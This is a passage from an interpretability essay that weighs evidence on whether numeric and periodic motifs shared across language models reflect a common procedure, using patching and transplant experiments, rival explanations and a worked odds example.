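A task may also be too broad a unit of analysis. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided four tasks into 32 variants and searched for circuits in each. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task, and for some pairs, neither variant's circuit explained behaviour on the other. A model might therefore use a motif for one phrasing of a task but not another. To test whether a model uses a motif, researchers should change it at several layers and in several phrasings of each task, and measure how the model's answers change.

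### Whether a common source explains it better

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common. Language models share much of their training text and usually the transformer design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence of convergence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

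Fu and colleagues tested how text influences the representation of numbers by training the same transformer on altered versions of a text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived, but a probe could no longer read a number's last digit. When they moved sequences of numbers from one text into another, the probe's score fell from 85 to 29, where 0 is chance. The frequency of each number was therefore enough to produce the peaks, but the probe's ability to read digits depended on context.

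The same researchers also reply to the objection with an experiment in which they trained networks only on addition, with numbers written in different bases. In base 10, a probe could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, it could read those for 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 it did no better than chance. These networks never saw ordinary text, so the periods must have come from the arithmetic and the way the numbers were written.

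Architecture is harder to rule out. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that trained language models were less similar to each other than models with random weights, with CKA scores of 0.612 and 0.864 respectively. By contrast, Mahner and colleagues found that untrained vision networks scored near the minimum on their measure. The two studies used different models, inputs and scores, so each result is a baseline only for its own method.

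Mahner and colleagues also found that differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions recurred. But all the trained models had learned from images, so regularities common to images could still explain why they recurred.

A model may inherit a motif from text and then use it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to retrain models with the text altered and the task unchanged, and then the reverse.

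### Whether the same operation serves each task

Feucht and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this premise. They ran the sum "6 + 8 =" through a model and moved part of the resulting activation into a question about months. If months and sums share a procedure, the model should answer "February", because 14 is two more than 12. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did so about as often as it answers ordinary questions correctly.

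They then patched in the other direction, moving the activation from "six months after August" into a sum. The model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the prediction held in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made the model name a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the patched model gave different numbers for them. A calculation on a circle of twelve months would have lost that difference.

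The model can do the addition correctly and still give the wrong month. For questions it had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching into a sum revealed the correct total in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, which take part in the addition for all four tasks. They form groups that handle different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10. Probes trained on sums could also steer answers about months, but the researchers had to increase the signal to ten times its normal strength.

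Llama therefore reuses a geometry across these tasks, but that geometry represents numbers, and a plot of the twelve months would not show this.

Another experiment tested whether a change in a number carries over between typed sums and pictures of sums. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B additions and subtractions in both formats. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions in which swapping two problems' coordinates also swapped their answers.

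Reusing directions from one format in the other, with the operation unchanged, recovered 53% of the effect of the second format's own directions. Fitting a rotation and a single change of scale raised this to 91% on held-out problems. Random rotations failed, and rescaling alone recovered less than 1%. Applying a map between formats and then one between operations did almost as well as a map fitted directly, for example from typed addition to pictured subtraction (80% against 81%).

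The researchers supplied the map, but limiting it to a rotation and one scale factor left them little freedom to force a fit. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a warning that unrestricted maps can align any network to any algorithm. In 22 dimensions, the restricted map has 232 adjustable numbers, compared with 484 for an arbitrary linear map, which recovered only slightly more (96%). Some transplants need no map. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learned subspaces that control syntax in one language, such as subject-verb agreement. The same subspaces controlled the same constructions in other languages, with significantly larger effects than in the controls.

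A harder objection to the Gemma result is that Juan and colleagues intervened late, in layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. By that point, addition and subtraction could have used separate procedures and still produced results in the same format.

The researchers partly addressed this worry by separating out the nine directions that determine which digit the model prints next. The other 13 still carried the number. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, swapping the number in those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the swapped-in number in 78% of cases. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model forms an abstract concept of the number before printing it. A simpler reading is that the 13 directions hold the rest of an answer the model is about to print. Transplanting the inputs before the calculation, and then disabling the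 components that perform the calculation, would show whether the tasks share the procedure as well as the format of its result.

The argument depends mostly on this premise. Once researchers have shown that one operation serves several tasks and works on new cases, the representation is principled wherever it came from. A common source is therefore a problem only for arguments based on the shape alone.

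### Five rival explanations and the tests that separate them

The table gives what each explanation of a shared motif predicts. Real cases may combine several of them.

| Explanation | Same analysis on an untrained network | Controls for smoothness and outliers | Text altered, task unchanged | Components that process the motif in one task silenced | Unseen value moved to another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
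| Shared principle | Motif absent | Motif survives | Motif stays | Both tasks suffer | Works |
| Data statistics | Motif absent | Motif survives | Motif changes | No firm prediction | Usually fails |
| Architecture | Motif often present | Motif survives | Motif stays | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| Measurement artefact | Motif often present | Motif disappears | No firm prediction | No effect specific to the motif | Fails |
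| Separate solutions of the same shape | Motif absent | Motif survives | Motif stays | Only one task suffers | Fails, unless a fitted map supplies the translation |

All five explanations allow the same shape to appear in many places, so more plots of centroids can't tell them apart. In the terms Joshi and colleagues use, they form an equivalence class until a test separates them. Only the tests in the last two columns can distinguish a shared principle from separate solutions with the same shape, and most studies of motifs include neither.

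### How far a result should shift the odds

Bassi and Tomar claim only that shared motifs would be evidence for principled representation, not that they would prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely shared motifs are if the representation is principled than if it is not. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between two explanations. In one, several tasks use a common procedure that works on a circle (shared principle). In the other, the models got the circle from their text and each task has its own procedure (data statistics). Suppose also that the chance of finding the circle in many models is 0.9 under a shared principle and 0.8 under data statistics. When the researcher finds it, the odds become

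1 × (0.9 / 0.8) = 1.125

so the probability of a shared principle rises only from 50% to 53%.

Next, the researcher moves a value from one task to another. Success has a probability of 0.8 under a shared principle and 0.2 under data statistics. If the transplant works, the odds become

1.125 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4.5

or a probability of about 82%. If it fails, the second factor is 0.2 / 0.8, and the probability falls to about 22%. Either way, the transplant shifts the odds fourfold.

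The first result is weak evidence, and finding the same circle in more models trained on similar text would strengthen it very little. Ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but findings from such models aren't independent. If text put the circle in the first model, it probably put it in the next one too. A model trained on quite different data would add more evidence.

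The value of the transplant also depends on its design. If the researcher fits a very flexible map, success is more likely even when the tasks have separate procedures. If the probability of success under the data-statistics explanation were 0.6 instead of 0.2, success would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

### Evidence that a motif is idiosyncratic

The opposite conclusion, that a motif is specific to one model or training run, also needs positive evidence. The best evidence would be another network that does the same task equally well with a different motif, as shown by a method that would have detected the original motif if it were there.

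Fu and colleagues came close to this with their addition networks. When numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, two optimisers (the procedures that adjust weights during training) produced the same periods. When every number had at most three digits and fitted in one token, the periods varied with the optimiser and the random seed. With one optimiser, one run eventually generalised to unseen sums and another never did.

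Their explanation is that long sums force the network to do modular arithmetic, because each three-digit block of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. Single-token sums never exceed 999, so they never wrap around. Arithmetic modulo 1,111 therefore fits the training examples just as well, and which form the network learns depends on chance.

Even this doesn't prove that the runs used different methods. The networks could all have used the same algorithm, adding angles on circles, but with different features because their circles had different periods. A probe for remainders after division by 10 would miss most of those circles.

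Models can also differ in how much they depend on a motif. In Juan and colleagues' experiments, the 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic features recovered 84% of the full effect on answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B. A researcher who studied only Llama might expect periodic features to matter as much in Gemma.

Idiosyncratic structure may be more common than published examples suggest. Mahner and colleagues asked people to look at the photographs that scored highest on each of about a thousand dimensions. Participants found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. But the less shared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities. Researchers who look for patterns they can recognise will tend to find the shared ones, and may overestimate how much models have in common.

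Failing to find a motif with PCA is weak evidence that it isn't there, because PCA ranks directions by how much the centroids vary along them, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose twelve centroids lie on a circle of radius 1, with a variance of 0.5 along each of its two axes, and also vary along five unrelated axes, with a variance of 5 along each. The circle then accounts for only about 4% of the total variance. The first five components explain the other 96%, so a researcher who keeps just enough components to reach 90% will discard the circle. A later layer could still read it perfectly by ignoring the other five axes.

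Bassi and Tomar found no clear order among their centroids for numeric magnitude, and a hidden motif of this kind is one possible reason. Researchers can strengthen such a negative result with a positive control, in which they add an artificial circle of known size to the activations and check that their method finds it. They can also search for directions that change the answer instead of directions with high variance.

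### The main cases, premise by premise

The grades in this table are judgements about the published evidence. "Untested" means that no experiment described so far addresses the premise directly.

| Case | Same motif | Not an artefact | Used in each task | Common source ruled out | Same operation, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassi and Tomar's ordered quantities in three models | Partly | Doubtful for brackets | Untested | Untested | Few shared heads; otherwise untested |
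| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and countdown in Llama-3.1-70B | Similar plots, no score | Yes in Haiku | Yes in Haiku, partly in Llama | Untested | Similar comparison, no swap between models |
| Modular addition in different network designs | Mostly, in the first layer of transformers | Yes | Yes, but only one task | Text yes, design partly | Disputed |
| Circle of months in several language models | Yes | Yes | As an input in two models | No | Not for the addition in Llama-3.1-8B |
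| Base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes, across four tasks |
| Answers to typed and pictured sums in Gemma4-12B | After rotation and scaling | Mostly | Yes | Untested | Partly; the procedures may differ |
| Ring memory in recurrent networks trained on 15 tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; the tasks overlap by design | Yes |

The two strongest cases are base-10 addition in Llama and the ring memory in recurrent networks. In both, researchers intervened on a network that performs several tasks. These cases are evidence that tasks can share a procedure within one network, but they don't show that networks of different designs share it.

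Bassi and Tomar's results don't yet satisfy the condition in their suggestion, because the geometry differed between tasks. They also acknowledge that their two central findings, place-cell tiling and strong twisting, come from different models. The suggestion could still be correct, but testing it would require a motif that recurs across tasks and models, with interventions in each.
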